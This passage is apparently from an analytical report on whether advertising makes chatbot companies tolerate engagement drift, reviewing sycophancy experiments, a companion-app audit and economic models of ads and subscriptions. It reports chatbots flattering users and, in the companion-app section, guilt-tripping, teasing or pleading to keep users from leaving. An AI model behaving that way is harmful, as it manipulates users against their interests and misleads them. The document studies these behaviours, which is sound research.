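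People who chose the agreeable chatbot tended to say that it understood them best and was easy to talk to. They were no more likely than the others to say that it gave the most useful advice. Some may have wanted warmth rather than agreement, since removing every validating phrase can make a reply sound cold. Even so, this is better evidence that agreement attracts people than the earlier experiments provided, because the alternatives included a chatbot that did not attack them.

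Together these results suggest that people prefer a chatbot that supports them to one that is neutral or critical, but that more agreement adds little appeal when the chatbot already agrees most of the time. An update that made a balanced chatbot more agreeable could therefore increase use, and reversing it could reduce use. However, no single experiment has tested the full range of agreeableness, and the appeal of agreement may also depend on the subject.

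### Three weeks of agreement

To see whether the appeal lasts, Ibrahim and colleagues assigned 1,364 people to a sycophantic, neutral or challenging chatbot, or to no chatbot, for three weeks. Those with a chatbot had 12 conversations about personal matters. The researchers chose topics where the user was considering something unwise, such as neglecting sleep or ending a friendship, so that uncritical support could do some harm.

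People with the sycophantic chatbot felt more understood by it from the beginning than people with the neutral one did, and the feeling grew faster. They also became almost as willing to take a personal problem to the chatbot as to close friends and family. The gap in willingness was 0.37 points smaller than in the neutral group, on a seven-point scale.

They were also less satisfied with their dealings with other people, scoring 5.51 out of 7 against 5.70 in the neutral group. The difference is small, at a fifth of a standard deviation. If you picked one person at random from each group, the one with the sycophantic chatbot would be less satisfied about 56 times in 100. The sycophantic group spent no less time with others. The researchers' analysis suggests that satisfaction fell because people felt nearly as well understood by the chatbot as by the people in their lives, so those people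 compared less favorably.

Although participants felt understood by the chatbot, they did not feel better understood by other people, and their emotional well-being did not differ measurably from that of the other groups. Ibrahim and colleagues note that this agrees with other trials of similar length. One of them, *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025), varied how strongly a chatbot sought a relationship with its users over 20 daily sessions.

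The three-week study is the best available evidence that agreement stays appealing over time, but it doesn't show whether agreement keeps people coming back. Participants earned a bonus for completing all 12 conversations, and about 84 percent did so. Dropout rates did not differ significantly between the three chatbots, but the bonus gave everyone a reason to stay and may have hidden any effect of the sycophantic chatbot on retention.

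### Delaying the goodbye

The clearest evidence that a chatbot's wording can change what people do comes from companion apps, which offer a chatbot as a friend or romantic partner. In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025) tested six popular apps. They had GPT-4o play a user who exchanged four messages with the companion and then said goodbye, and they collected 200 replies from each app.

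In five of the apps, 37 percent of the replies were attempts to keep the user from leaving. Some made the user feel guilty, some hinted at a secret, and some ignored the goodbye. The sixth, a wellness app called Flourish, produced no such replies. Its company is a public benefit corporation, a type of business with a stated social purpose.

PolyBuzz and Talkie had the highest rates, at 59 and 57 percent, and both carried ads. Chai also carried ads but had the lowest rate of the five, at 13.5 percent. Replika and Character.ai, which the researchers did not list as carrying ads, came in between. All five also sold premium features. Five apps are too few to tell whether advertising made any difference. The audit also doesn't show that anyone designed these replies, since a model could pick up clingy farewells from the fiction it was trained on.

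To test whether such replies keep people chatting, the researchers had 1,161 people talk to a companion chatbot for 15 minutes and then send it a goodbye. Participants knew they could leave or keep chatting after it replied. In a separate experiment, 1,137 people read an exchange in which an imaginary app gave either one of the same replies or a plain goodbye, then rated how likely they would be to stop using the app.

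| Chatbot's reply to the goodbye | Average time people stayed | Average messages they sent | Intention to stop using the app (out of 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary goodbye | 16 seconds | 0.2 | 46 |
| Teaser about one more thing it wants to say | 98 seconds | 3.6 | 43 |
| Grabbing the user's arm | 63 seconds | 1.6 | 74 |
| Demanding an answer | 55 seconds | 1.5 | 60 |
| Complaining that the user is leaving so soon | 43 seconds | 1.0 | 48 |
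| Pleading that it needs the user | 42 seconds | 0.9 | 70 |

Every tactic kept people in the conversation longer, but enjoyment did not explain why. The teaser made people curious, while several other tactics made them angry, and they stayed to object. Many people also kept talking to be polite. De Freitas and colleagues read 250 of the conversations that continued and found that three quarters of the participants had repeated that they wanted to leave.

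The teaser held people longest without making them more inclined to abandon the app. It also needed no prior relationship, since in a further experiment with 1,160 people it worked as well after five minutes of conversation as after fifteen. A general chatbot that ended its answers by hinting at something more could probably produce a similar effect. But each participant saw the teaser only once, and people may learn to ignore it if the promised extra is usually worthless.

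These results also show a weakness in measuring appeal by asking people what they liked. Conlon and Schwardmann would have detected an enjoyable or useful chatbot, but they might well have missed one that held people's attention without being either.

### What heavy use does and doesn't show

Researchers from OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology followed 981 people for four weeks and collected more than 300,000 messages, or about 11 a day per person. Their study, *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (2025), is often cited as evidence that heavy use is harmful. The heaviest users tended to be lonelier, more emotionally dependent on the chatbot and more likely to use it in ways that caused them problems.

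In this randomised trial, the researchers assigned things such as conversation topics, but participants chose how much to use the chatbot. The relationship between use and loneliness is therefore a correlation with several possible explanations. Heavy use may have made people lonely by replacing time with other people. Lonely people may have used the chatbot more because they had fewer others to talk to. Or something else, such as losing a job, may have left people with more free time and less company.

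Adjusting for how lonely people were at the start would only partly rule this out. Someone whose relationship ended in the second week would become lonelier and might also chat more, even if the chatbot had no effect. To isolate the effect of use, researchers would have to assign some people to chat for longer than others and compare the groups afterwards.

The correlation also has little bearing on whether agreeable behaviour causes use, but it matters more to how drift is defined. A company that treats time spent as a sign of satisfaction would count some of its unhappiest users among its greatest successes, whatever made them unhappy.

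The most extreme cases are people whose conversations have fed delusions. For *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026), Moore, Anthis and colleagues obtained chat logs from 19 people who reported psychological harm. The logs contained 391,562 user and chatbot messages, an average of about 20,600 per person. More than 80 percent of the chatbot messages showed signs of sycophancy. Conversations tended to continue much longer after messages expressing romantic interest or friendship.

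That pattern could mean that affection kept people talking, but people who were already absorbed in a conversation may also have been more likely to invite affection. Moore and colleagues allow for both explanations. They also selected people because something had gone wrong, so the logs can't show how often a chatbot's affection keeps people talking, or how many people receive similar messages and close the app.

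### How the findings fit together

The studies disagree less than they seem to, partly because they looked at different kinds of agreement. Du, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Alignment Without Understanding*, distinguish agreement with a user's facts, judgements and feelings. Someone forecasting a company's earnings wants the correct number and can lose money if the chatbot agrees with a wrong one. But a user describing a quarrel with a sister may want sympathy as much as advice, and has no score to show whether the advice was good.

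The same split appears when people discuss chatbots with each other. Noshin, Ahmed and Sultana (2026), in *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI*, analysed 3,600 posts and about 140,000 comments from a ChatGPT forum on Reddit. Many users found praise irritating, especially at the start of an answer to a technical question, but people dealing with trauma, mental illness or isolation often sought and valued affirmation. Forum users are not typical of ChatGPT users in general, but their accounts fit the experiments well.

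How obvious the flattery is probably matters too. In *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026), people easily distinguished highly sycophantic chatbots from less sycophantic ones, and the difference was greatest for uncritical agreement. Yet participants in Cheng and colleagues' experiments often described the sycophantic chatbot as objective or fair. People can recognise flattery when they are asked in a questionnaire to look for it, but they may mistake it for good judgement when it supports their side of a quarrel. Regular users may also learn to discount flattery they recognise. Conlon and Schwardmann propose this as one reason sycophantic advice did so little to push people further in the direction they were leaning.

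None of the experiments measured the outcome a company cares about most, which is whether users keep coming back. Conlon and Schwardmann asked people in a paid study to choose a chatbot for another task, and Cheng and colleagues asked people how likely they were to return. De Freitas and colleagues observed behaviour, but only for a few minutes. Nobody has published a trial that gave ordinary, unpaid users chatbots with different levels of sycophancy and counted who was still using them a month later. OpenAI's A/B test of its April 2025 update came close to such a trial. Companies can run these trials, but they rarely release the results.

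Averages could also hide a large effect on a few people. Suppose that 2 percent of users chat ten times as much as everyone else, and so account for about 17 percent of all use. If an update leads them to chat 50 percent more and everyone else's use stays the same, total use rises by more than 8 percent. An experiment with 1,500 people would include only about 30 of these users, and their response could easily be lost in the average.

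This possibility has little experimental support so far. Ibrahim and colleagues looked for stronger effects among people with weaker social ties or more agreeable personalities but found none. In the decision experiment, people who used AI at least weekly were, if anything, less swayed by sycophancy than others. But these studies recruited paid online survey-takers, and probably included few people in a similar state to those whose logs Moore and colleagues collected.

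### Which kinds of drift raise use

The case is strongest for drift towards validation in personal conversations. People prefer a chatbot that takes their side, still feel understood by it after three weeks, and become more willing to bring it their problems. That willingness probably leads them to return, though this is unproven. Users also find this kind of drift hard to notice and have little reason to complain about it.

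Teasers and other hooks at the end of an answer almost certainly lengthen conversations, at least at first, but it is unknown whether they bring people back the next day. Pleading and coercion, which are cruder, seem like a poor choice even for a company that cares only about use, because they gain less time than a teaser and make people want to leave the app. Drift toward these cruder tactics might increase the messages sent in a week but reduce retention several months later.

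Effusive praise probably doesn't make people use a chatbot more for practical work, and may make them use it less. Someone who wants a bug fixed or a tax bill estimated gains nothing from hearing that the question was brilliant, and can often tell when the answer is wrong. In this kind of work, a company that wants people to use its chatbot more already has a reason to correct this behaviour, however it earns its money.

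The first premise therefore holds for only some kinds of drift. It is most believable for conversations about relationships, worries and plans, where people want support and can't easily check the advice.

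## What extra use is worth under each business model

Extra use brings in money under some business models and only adds costs under others. The second premise is that extra use is worth more to a company that depends on advertising. At 2026 prices, this is not yet true of ChatGPT's average free user, who costs more to serve than the ads bring in. It would become true if OpenAI came close to its 2030 advertising targets.

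### What an ad earns

When ads arrived in ChatGPT in February 2026, OpenAI charged a CPM of $60, or 6 cents each time a user saw an ad. Within ten weeks, some advertisers were paying as little as $25, or 2.5 cents an impression, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI's ChatGPT ads just went cost-per-click*. The advertising firm StackAdapt was offering selected buyers a CPM of $15, or 1.5 cents an impression. The Keyword gives a range of $15 to $40, depending on the product category.

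Advertisers initially bid $3 to $5 per click. Osmundson (2026) reported in *6 Months Into ChatGPT Ads* that by September bids ranged from $3 to $22, and that OpenAI had published no benchmarks to explain the range. The price of a click multiplied by the share of impressions that people click gives the revenue per impression, which can be compared with a CPM, the price of 1,000 impressions. At $3 a click, OpenAI needs one click for every 120 impressions to earn as much as it would from a $25 CPM.

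These prices may be too high to last. *ChatGPT ad visits earn shops $0.89 against $2.45 for Google search ads* (Rijo, 2026) describes a study by Maximilian Kaiser and Christian Schulze, who followed 1,898 online shops as OpenAI introduced ads country by country. In the United States, shops made an average of $0.89 in sales per visit from a ChatGPT ad, compared with $2.45 per visit from a Google search ad. A ChatGPT click would have to cost about $0.26 to give advertisers the same return as a Google click. The largest account with publicly known prices paid $1.72 per click, nearly twice the average sales from a ChatGPT ad visit.

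*Google Search Ad Visits Out-Earned ChatGPT Ads In U.S.* (Southern, 2026) reports that most advertisers in the data saw no sales from these visits. *ChatGPT Ads Reaches $1B* (MediaPost, 2026) notes that agencies were complaining of weak results days before OpenAI announced its $1 billion run rate. Some advertisers are probably paying to experiment, and may pay less once they know what a click is worth to them.

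### What a reply costs

AI companies charge developers by the token, a piece of text that is often shorter than a word. *Explaining inference cost* (Rijo, 2026) prices a request with a 2,000-token prompt and a 500-token answer at 0.045 cents with Anthropic's small Haiku 5.5 model and about 0.9 cents with Google's Gemini 4 Argon. Before they answer, many models also reason at length in text the user never sees. With 10,000 tokens of such reasoning, the Argon request costs about 11 cents.

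A company's costs may differ from its prices. Kaiser and Schulze estimate that a free ChatGPT user costs about $5 a year in computing. If that user gets four answers a day, or roughly 1,500 a year, each answer costs about a third of a cent.

The research group Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent about $4 billion on running its models for all its users between August and December 2025, against revenue of $6 billion. Such costs can change quickly. The Decoder reports that they quadrupled in 2025, while Palazzolo reports in *OpenAI Discovers New Way to Cut Inference Costs in Half* that engineers told colleagues they could more than halve the cost of running existing models. If companies spend such savings on longer reasoning, a reply may cost as much as before.

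### One more reply under five arrangements

The marginal revenue of use depends on what a company charges for. Let *q* be the share of replies that carry an ad and *c* the computing cost of a reply. With ads that advertisers buy by the impression, one more reply earns

*q* × CPM / 1,000 − *c*.

If advertisers pay by the click, it earns

*q* × *k* × *b* − *c*,

where *k* is the share of ads that people click and *b* is the price of a click. A subscriber on a flat plan pays nothing extra, so one more reply earns −*c*, and the same is true when an employer pays a fixed price for each employee's account, or seat. A developer on usage-based billing pays an amount *t* for the reply, which leaves *t* − *c*.

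The table below assumes that 13 percent of replies carry an ad, as Robinson found in June. It uses a price of $25 per thousand ad impressions, a click price of $3, a click rate of 1 percent and a computing cost of a third of a cent. For usage billing, it uses the Argon price and assumes that half of it covers computing. The click rate and the developer margin are guesses, since the companies don't publish them.

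| Arrangement | Revenue from one more reply | Computing cost | What is left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ads paid per impression | 0.33 cents | 0.33 cents | about zero |
| Ads paid per click | 0.39 cents | 0.33 cents | 0.06 cents |
| Flat subscription | nothing | 0.33 cents | −0.33 cents |
| Enterprise seat | nothing | 0.33 cents | −0.33 cents |
| Usage-based billing | 0.90 cents | 0.45 cents | 0.45 cents |

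On these assumptions, ad revenue roughly covers the computing cost of the reply that carries the ads, and usage billing rewards extra use the most. The ad figures are sensitive to the price of a click. If that price fell to $0.26, revenue per reply would drop to 0.03 cents, a tenth of the computing cost.

Heavy users can be very expensive on a flat subscription. In January 2025 Sam Altman said that OpenAI was losing money on its $200-a-month Pro plan because subscribers used it more than expected. Contrary Research, the research arm of an investment firm, reports that some users of coding tools ran up more than $35,000 in costs in a month while paying $200. Such a company would profit most from subscribers who value the chatbot highly and use it little. It still has a strong reason to please them, because it loses $240 a year when someone cancels a $20-a-month plan.

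Enterprise seats are similar, except that the person who uses the chatbot usually doesn't decide whether to renew. An employer may look at how often its staff use the tool, and drift could raise that number. But the employer may also see the work they produce with the tool, which flattery is unlikely to improve.

Usage billing rewards drift most directly, because a chatbot that adds a paragraph or a question to every answer increases the bill. Developers pay even for the model's hidden reasoning, but they can see what they are paying and switch to another model. Google advertises that Gemini 3.6 Flash uses 17 percent fewer output tokens than its predecessor, which suggests that these customers dislike waste. The developer of a companion app may tolerate more drift if long conversations earn the app more than they cost.

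### A shopping question and an hour of companionship

Conversations differ widely from these averages. Suppose someone asks ChatGPT which running shoes to buy. *ChatGPT shows adverts for a quarter of commercial search queries* (Kitson, 2026) reports that the marketing software company SE Ranking tried 50,000 prompts and found ads on 25 to 30 percent of commercial queries. If we use the 25 percent figure and assume that 2 percent of people click on an ad and the advertiser pays $5 per click, the question brings in 2.5 cents on average. OpenAI keeps about 2.2 cents of that after computing costs.

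Suppose someone spends an hour telling ChatGPT about a lonely weekend and receives 30 replies. OpenAI keeps ads away from sensitive subjects, and few advertisers would have anything suitable to sell. If 1 percent of the replies carry an ad, half a percent of those ads get a click and a click earns OpenAI $3, the company makes less than half a cent from the hour. The computing costs 10 cents, and probably more, because the model has to process a longer conversation with each new message.

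Advertisers pay for the chance of a sale, so a user choosing shoes is valuable because they may be minutes away from buying. Extra time spent with the chatbot matters only as far as it produces such moments. This counts against the argument that advertising makes companies tolerate drift, because a chatbot's agreement appeals to people most in personal conversations, where ads earn least.

This argument has limits, because ChatGPT can show ads to people who haven't said they want to buy something. The data company Similarweb found that 83 percent of the queries that triggered ads in ChatGPT would never have triggered a keyword-based ad, according to PYMNTS's *83% of ChatGPT Ad Triggers Don't Exist in Traditional Search* (2026). Someone who describes a lonely weekend might mention a dog, a hobby or a trip, and the system could match an ad to any of these. But showing an ad doesn't guarantee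 a sale, and the weak sales Kaiser and Schulze found may partly reflect ads shown to people who weren't close to buying anything.

The other reason is habit, since a person who confides in a chatbot may later ask it which shoes to buy. Nobody has published data on how often this happens, and it is probably the most important unknown in the ad-funded case.

A shortage of conversations also isn't limiting ad revenue at present. If 13 percent of replies carry ads, OpenAI could earn more by putting ads in some of the other 87 percent. Microsoft's Copilot experiment raised revenue this way, by changing when ads appeared.

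### When leaving a drift in place pays

A company that cared only about money would leave a drift in place when

*g* × (*R* − *C*) > *L*.

The symbols stand for the following:

- *g* is the proportional rise in use that the drift causes, so a 5 percent rise is 0.05.
- *R* is the yearly revenue that grows in step with use.
- *C* is the yearly computing cost of that use.
- *L* is the yearly loss the company expects if it leaves the drift alone.

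The expected loss is *L* = *K* + *D* + *pF*, where *K* is the cost of dealing with complaints, *D* is the profit lost when annoyed users leave, *p* is the chance of a lawsuit or fine in a given year, and *F* is the cost of that lawsuit or fine. For example, if complaints cost $10 million, departures cost $40 million and there is a 10 percent chance of a $1 billion fine, *L* is $150 million. These numbers are illustrative, and a larger company would probably face larger losses.

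The rule assumes extra use earns as much as existing use. Drift is likely to add conversations that are less commercial than average, and advertisers with fixed budgets won't spend more because there are more places to advertise. Multiplying *g* by *R* therefore gives an upper limit on the added revenue, unless drift also makes people more likely to buy.

### A 5 percent rise in use

If drift raised use by 5 percent, OpenAI would earn at most $50 million a year in extra ad revenue at its August run rate of $1 billion, and up to $5 billion at a run rate of $100 billion.

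The larger figure is OpenAI's projection for 2030, reported by Axios. The Information reported nearly the same number, $102 billion out of total revenue of $284 billion, but doubted that anyone could take forecasts so far ahead seriously. The agreement between the two reports confirms what OpenAI projected, but doesn't make the projection more likely to come true.

Computing costs change the estimate for 2026. OpenAI says ChatGPT has more than a billion weekly users, and most of them don't pay. If a billion free users cost $5 a year each, 5 percent more use adds $250 million a year in costs. The second row below uses the $3 billion pace that OpenAI reached after Cyber Monday and assumes that computing costs have halved. The last row assumes the 2.75 billion weekly users in OpenAI's projection, again at $5 each.

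| Case | Yearly ad revenue | Most that 5% more use adds | Extra computing cost | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| August 2026 | $1 billion | $50 million | $250 million | −$200 million |
| After Cyber Monday, with computing at half the cost | $3 billion | $150 million | $125 million | $25 million |
| OpenAI's 2030 projection | $100 billion | $5 billion | $690 million | $4.3 billion |

In August the company would have gained by correcting the drift even if nobody had complained. In the second case the company gains from the drift, but by much less than the illustrative loss of $150 million, so correcting it still pays. In the third, correcting it would make financial sense only if complaints and lawsuits cost more than $4 billion a year.

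These figures are worldwide averages, and ads had only just reached many countries by August. OpenAI presumably earned more than a dollar per free user in the United States, where ads had run for months. Ad revenue from extra use there may already have covered the cost of serving it.

To meet the 2030 projection, ad revenue would have to grow a hundredfold from August's level while the number of users grew less than threefold, so each user would have to bring in about 36 times as much. A 5 percent rise in use would contribute little to that. OpenAI would need far more ads, much higher prices or ads that people act on more often. But those changes would make every additional conversation worth more, along with any drift that produced it.

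### The same drift in a subscription business

A subscription company gains from the same drift only if the drift makes people renew or upgrade. Suppose a chatbot has 35 million subscribers, who each pay $20 a month and cost $5 a month to serve. *ChatGPT Shows Ads* gives 35 million as the number of Plus and Pro users in October 2025. Suppose also that 5 percent of subscribers cancel every month and that new sign-ups exactly replace them.

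Suppose a drift raises use by 5 percent. Existing subscribers pay no more, and their extra use costs the company $105 million a year. But suppose the drift also reduces cancellations from 5 percent a month to 4.75 percent. With the same number of sign-ups, the service would eventually settle at 36.8 million subscribers. The additional 1.8 million would pay about $440 million a year. After all computing costs, the company would be about $220 million a year better off.

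That is more than both the $50 million in ad revenue from the same rise in use in August and the illustrative loss of $150 million. On these assumptions, a subscription company would leave the drift in place at a time when an ad-funded one would correct it.

The result depends heavily on the link between use and renewal, which no published experiment has measured. If cancellations fell by 1 percent, from 5 percent a month to 4.95, the company would lose about $40 million a year. It would break even if they fell by about 1.7 percent. Even with the larger fall in cancellations, the company would lose about $20 million in the first year, because all its subscribers would immediately use more computing power while the saved subscriptions built up month by month, so someone reading a quarterly report might see only the higher costs.

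Upgrades also make extra use worth more to the company. Free plans limit how much people can use a chatbot, so drift that increases use will make more of them hit the limit. Suppose one more free user in a thousand subscribes to Plus as a result. With a billion free users, that is a million subscribers paying $240 million a year, or $180 million after computing costs. Together with the $50 million from ads, this nearly covers the $250 million cost of the extra free use, and most of the money comes from upgrades.

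One in a thousand is more significant than it may sound, because few people pay at all. *A handful of American households pay for AI* (Bisaha, 2026) reports that only 3 percent of American households pay for AI for personal use, although the number is growing.

OpenAI would gain more from the same drift under usage billing if its other projections came true. The Decoder reports that OpenAI is targeting $47.5 billion in sales to developers in 2030. A 5 percent rise in developers' use would add about $2.4 billion in revenue before computing costs, without any advertising.

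### Why free users are worth keeping

Kaiser and Schulze estimate that ads bring in about $1 a year per free user, so OpenAI loses roughly $4 on each. A company that looked only at this year's income would want free users to chat less, or to leave. But OpenAI keeps expanding its free service, which makes sense only if it expects these users to be worth more later.

Free users could become subscribers. One Plus subscriber pays as much in a year as ads now earn from 240 free users. Free users could also become more valuable to advertisers. According to Kaiser and Schulze, OpenAI's projections for 2030 imply about $40 a year in ad revenue per free user. If computing costs stayed at $5 per user, someone on the free plan would go from losing OpenAI $4 a year to earning it $35. Losing that person now because a correction made ChatGPT less charming would be expensive, even though each of their conversations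 currently loses money.

Under both prospects, retention is worth much more than long conversations. A user who asks two questions a day for five years is a better customer than one who talks all night for a month and then stops. A company therefore has most reason to tolerate drift that makes people feel understood and come back, while teasers that only prolong a conversation mostly add to computing costs.

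Advertising makes the greatest difference with people who will never pay, a group that includes most of ChatGPT's users. Every message they send costs a subscription company money, and they benefit it only by recommending the chatbot to others or providing feedback. If ads earned $40 a year from each of them, the company would have a reason to keep them coming back for as long as it could.

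## What economic models predict about advertising, quality and addictive design

Calculations of what extra use is worth to a company don't account for users leaving, rivals attracting them, or the company changing its prices or showing fewer ads. Economic models include these choices and their effects on one another. Five such models are relevant to whether advertising makes chatbot companies more likely to tolerate engagement drift, although none was designed to test that claim and only three are about AI.

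### A service that is worse to join and harder to put down

*Addictive Platforms* (Ichihashi and Kim, 2022) models free services that earn money in proportion to the time people spend on them. Each service chooses how addictive to be. People see those choices, decide which services to join, and then divide their time among them. Greater addictiveness lowers the value of joining a service but raises the value of each extra minute for someone who has joined. Read receipts in a messaging app may work this way, since users might prefer to avoid the pressure they create but will check the app more because of it.

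The person's gain from one service is *u*(*a*, *d*) − *C*(*a*), where *a* is the time they spend, *d* is the service's addictiveness and *C* is what their time is worth elsewhere. For a numerical case, Ichihashi and Kim use

*u*(*a*, *d*) = 1 − e^(−(*a* − *d*)) and *C*(*a*) = 0.5*a*.

The units are arbitrary, but *a* can be read as hours a day. With no addictiveness (*d* = 0), the person stops after 0.69 hours, or about 42 minutes, when they would lose more than they gain from another minute. Any increase in *d* lengthens that time by an equal amount. If the person has an hour or more to spare, a service without rivals raises *d* to 0.31. The person then stays for an hour and is no better off than if they had never joined.

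If the person has only half an hour, they spend all of it on the service anyway, and the service gains nothing by being addictive. But when a rival arrives, each service can take minutes from the other. Both become slightly addictive, the total time stays at half an hour, and the person is worse off than with a single service. Working through the formulas gives these results:

| Time available | Number of services | Addictiveness if free | User's gain if free | User's gain if paid |
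|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 minutes | One | 0 | 0.14 | 0 |
| 30 minutes | Two | 0.05 | 0.11 | 0.09 |
| 60 minutes | One | 0.31 | 0 | 0 |
| 60 minutes | Two | 0.16 | 0.07 | 0.02 |

If the person has an hour available, competition helps them, because they can drop a service that has become too unpleasant and still have the other. In this example, a second free service starts to benefit the person once they have about 49 minutes.

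The last column covers services that charge a flat price. Their income doesn't depend on how long people stay, so they set addictiveness to zero. This result is the closest any of the five models comes to the claim that advertising makes companies more likely to tolerate engagement drift.

Yet users never do better with the paid services in this example, and usually do worse. A single company charges them everything the service is worth, while two companies can each charge for the value their service adds for someone who already has the other. Competing free services have to leave users with more of the benefit, because someone who drops one can spend the saved time on another addictive service. Ichihashi and Kim prove that users are better off with free services whenever at least two compete and users have a fixed amount of time with no other use. So even if advertising leads to more drift,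 users may still prefer the free service to the paid one.

The model's result for paid services depends on people buying once, so it leaves out what a subscription company gains if drift makes people slower to cancel. For ad-funded services, the model assumes that every extra minute of use is profitable, which was not yet true of ChatGPT's average free user in 2026.

### Users who trust ads too much

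Advertising can also harm people who spend no extra time on a service. In *Online Business Models, Digital Ads, and User Welfare*, Acemoglu, Huttenlocher and colleagues (2025) model a platform that offers entertainment, a firm that sells a product, and users who learn about the product from ads. The platform can charge users a fee, charge the firm for advertising, or do both. Some users understand how ads work, but naive users underestimate how often an ad will make an unsuitable product look appealing.

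In one of their examples, the product suits half of all users. The ad appeals to 70 percent of the people it suits and 30 percent of the people it doesn't. Users who understand this put the chance that the product suits them at 70 percent if they like the ad and 30 percent if they don't. The average is still 50 percent, so these users buy no more in total than they would have without the ad.

The naive users in the example believe that an unsuitable product never looks appealing. If an ad is appealing, they are certain the product suits them, and if it isn't, they still think there is a 23 percent chance that it does. Their average estimate of that chance rises to 62 percent, and they buy too much. In the model, all the advertising income comes from these users. If ads are misleading enough, the platform shows naive users so many that they almost don't care whether they stay, and it either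 charges everyone else a subscription or loses them. The firm selling the product also raises its price because demand has grown. Both kinds of user end up worse off than if the platform didn't exist, even those who never see an ad.

That harm comes from people buying too much. People in the model spend a fixed amount of time on the platform, so a more absorbing service would earn nothing extra and the platform has no reason to tolerate drift. The result supports the argument about drift only indirectly, by showing that an ad-funded business can profit most when its users have poor judgement. When Acemoglu and colleagues let the platform choose how persuasive its ads are, it had even more reason to target naive users.

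A chatbot could connect the two problems. If months of agreement make people less sceptical, they may also trust the ads beneath the answers too much. Drift would then raise sales without making conversations longer. The model may not suit every use of a chatbot, since Acemoglu and colleagues say it fits less well when people are mainly searching for something and have no choice of plan. Someone asking ChatGPT about running shoes is close to searching, though they can choose between plans.

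### When a chatbot should show an ad

Zhang, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *An Economic Framework for Generative Engines*, consider a narrower choice. Each time a non-subscriber asks a question, the company decides whether its answer will carry an ad. An ad brings in money now if the person reads the answer, but repeated ads make people more likely to leave. Answers without ads build up good experience, which keeps people coming back and eventually persuades some of them to subscribe. The company should show the ad when

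*e* × *r* ≥ *β* × (*V*₀ − *V*₁).

Here *e* is the chance that the person reads the answer, *r* is what the ad earns if they do, and *β* is how much the company values the future. *V*₀ is the income the company expects from the person later if it leaves the ad out, and *V*₁ is that income if it shows the ad. For example, if there is an 80 percent chance that the person reads the answer and the ad earns 2.5 cents when they do, showing the ad brings in 2 cents on average. The company should leave the ad out if showing it would reduce the person's future value to the company by more than 2 cents. Computing costs don't appear in the rule because both answers cost the same to produce.

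Zhang and colleagues also simulated 500 users over 20 rounds. Showing an ad with every answer raised income early but drove users away and slowed subscriptions, and switching to ad-free answers later did not recover the loss. The most profitable policy mixed answers with ads and answers without them. A company that values the future more shows fewer ads.

This limits the number of ads, but the model doesn't cover drift, because the company in it can't change what the answers say. If it could make the answers more agreeable, people might be more likely to read them and less likely to leave because of the ads. Each ad would then cost the company less in lost future income, so it could show more.

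### Ads that earn more when answers are better

In Ji, Xu and Feng (2026), in *Monetizing Intelligence*, the company does choose the quality of its answers. It offers several plans, each with its own quality, number of ads and price, to people who differ in how much they value quality. Better answers cost more to produce. Ads reduce the quality that people experience from *q* to

*q*(1 − *δα*),

where *α* is the amount of advertising, from 0 to 1, and *δ* is the damage it does.

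Ads also earn more when the answers are better, because a chatbot that understands what someone needs can match them with a suitable product. This formalizes Ben Thompson's argument that advertising can improve ChatGPT. In the model, advertising can pay for useful answers for people who would get nothing from a company that sold only subscriptions. When computing gets cheaper, the company improves its answers and shows fewer ads. In one example, halving the cost of computing raised total ad revenue by 3.6 percent, although no user saw more ads.

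Ads can hurt people on the more expensive plans. When ads make the middle plans worse, subscribers to the best plan have a poorer alternative, so the company can charge them more for the same service.

A limit on advertising can therefore help users more than a ban. Ji and colleagues calculate the total gain to users when ads are very damaging (*δ* = 0.9). The table also shows the result, calculated from the model's formulas, for someone who values quality slightly less than average (0.4 on a scale from 0 to 1).

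| Rule on advertising | Quality the company supplies to this person | Quality the person experiences | Total gain to all users |
|---|---|---|---|
| No limit | 0.48 | 0.05 | 0.032 |
| Cap at 78 percent of the maximum | 0.33 | 0.10 | 0.049 |
| Ban | 0 | 0 | 0.042 |

The cap on advertising leads the company to supply lower quality, because each ad-supported answer earns less. Even so, the quality the person experiences roughly doubles, since the remaining ads do less damage. A ban would remove that damage, but also the income that paid for this person's answers.

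The cap has to be at the right level. In the same case, a much stricter cap is worse for users than a ban, because the cap removes most of the funding but leaves some of the damage. In other cases, even a slight cap reduces users' total gain. Ji and colleagues assume that better answers make ads more valuable, but nobody has measured by how much. They also assume that users judge the quality of answers correctly, but people often misjudge flattering ones.

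### Sycophancy without a reward for agreement

Cheng and Reshidi (2026) show in *AI Sycophancy from Surprise-Based Verification* that a company may want a sycophantic chatbot even if it gains nothing from agreement itself. In their model, the company has advertised how reliable its chatbot is, perhaps with results on hard mathematics problems. A user asks about something else, such as tax, and doesn't know whether the chatbot is as reliable there. The company wants each answer to seem to come from a chatbot as reliable as the one it advertised.

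Suppose a user expects a renovation to cost $10,000. The chatbot has weak evidence pointing to $20,000, so its best estimate is $13,000. An answer between $10,000 and $13,000 would be sycophantic, because it is closer to the user's expectation than the chatbot's own estimate is, while an answer above $13,000 would be an exaggeration.

If the user never checks answers, the company's best policy is to exaggerate. A chatbot with better evidence would give it more weight and depart further from the user's expectations, so answers far from those expectations look reliable. With Cheng and Reshidi's illustrative precision values, the chatbot would multiply the $3,000 difference by 1.8 and answer $15,400. If users check a quarter of all answers at random, exaggeration becomes riskier, and the answer falls to about $13,600.

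Now suppose users mostly check answers that surprise them. A user may accept an estimate of $10,500 but would call a builder about one of $15,000. Any check hurts the company because the chatbot's estimates are less accurate than advertised, so the company does better with answers that don't prompt one. In an example where checking rises steeply with surprise, the company's best policy is to give sycophantic answers for about 85 percent of the chatbot's estimates.

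This incentive doesn't depend on advertising, since a subscription company also needs users to believe in its chatbot. Removing rewards for agreement from training would not remove the incentive either. Drift could also arise across releases. In the model, if a company claims ever better results but its chatbot improves little on everyday topics, the best policy is to make the chatbot sycophantic over a wider range of answers. Sycophancy disappears once the chatbot is nearly as good on those topics as the company claims.

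A company's source of income could still matter because it affects who its customers are. The company gains little from a chatbot that agrees with a programmer who tests every piece of code, but it could gain more when the user wants advice about a friend and may check only an answer they dislike. On this view, selling to businesses would limit sycophancy because business users check answers more consistently, and an ad-free chatbot for personal advice would have the same problem as one with ads.

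### What the models assume

The five models reach different conclusions partly because their companies control different things and their users make different mistakes.

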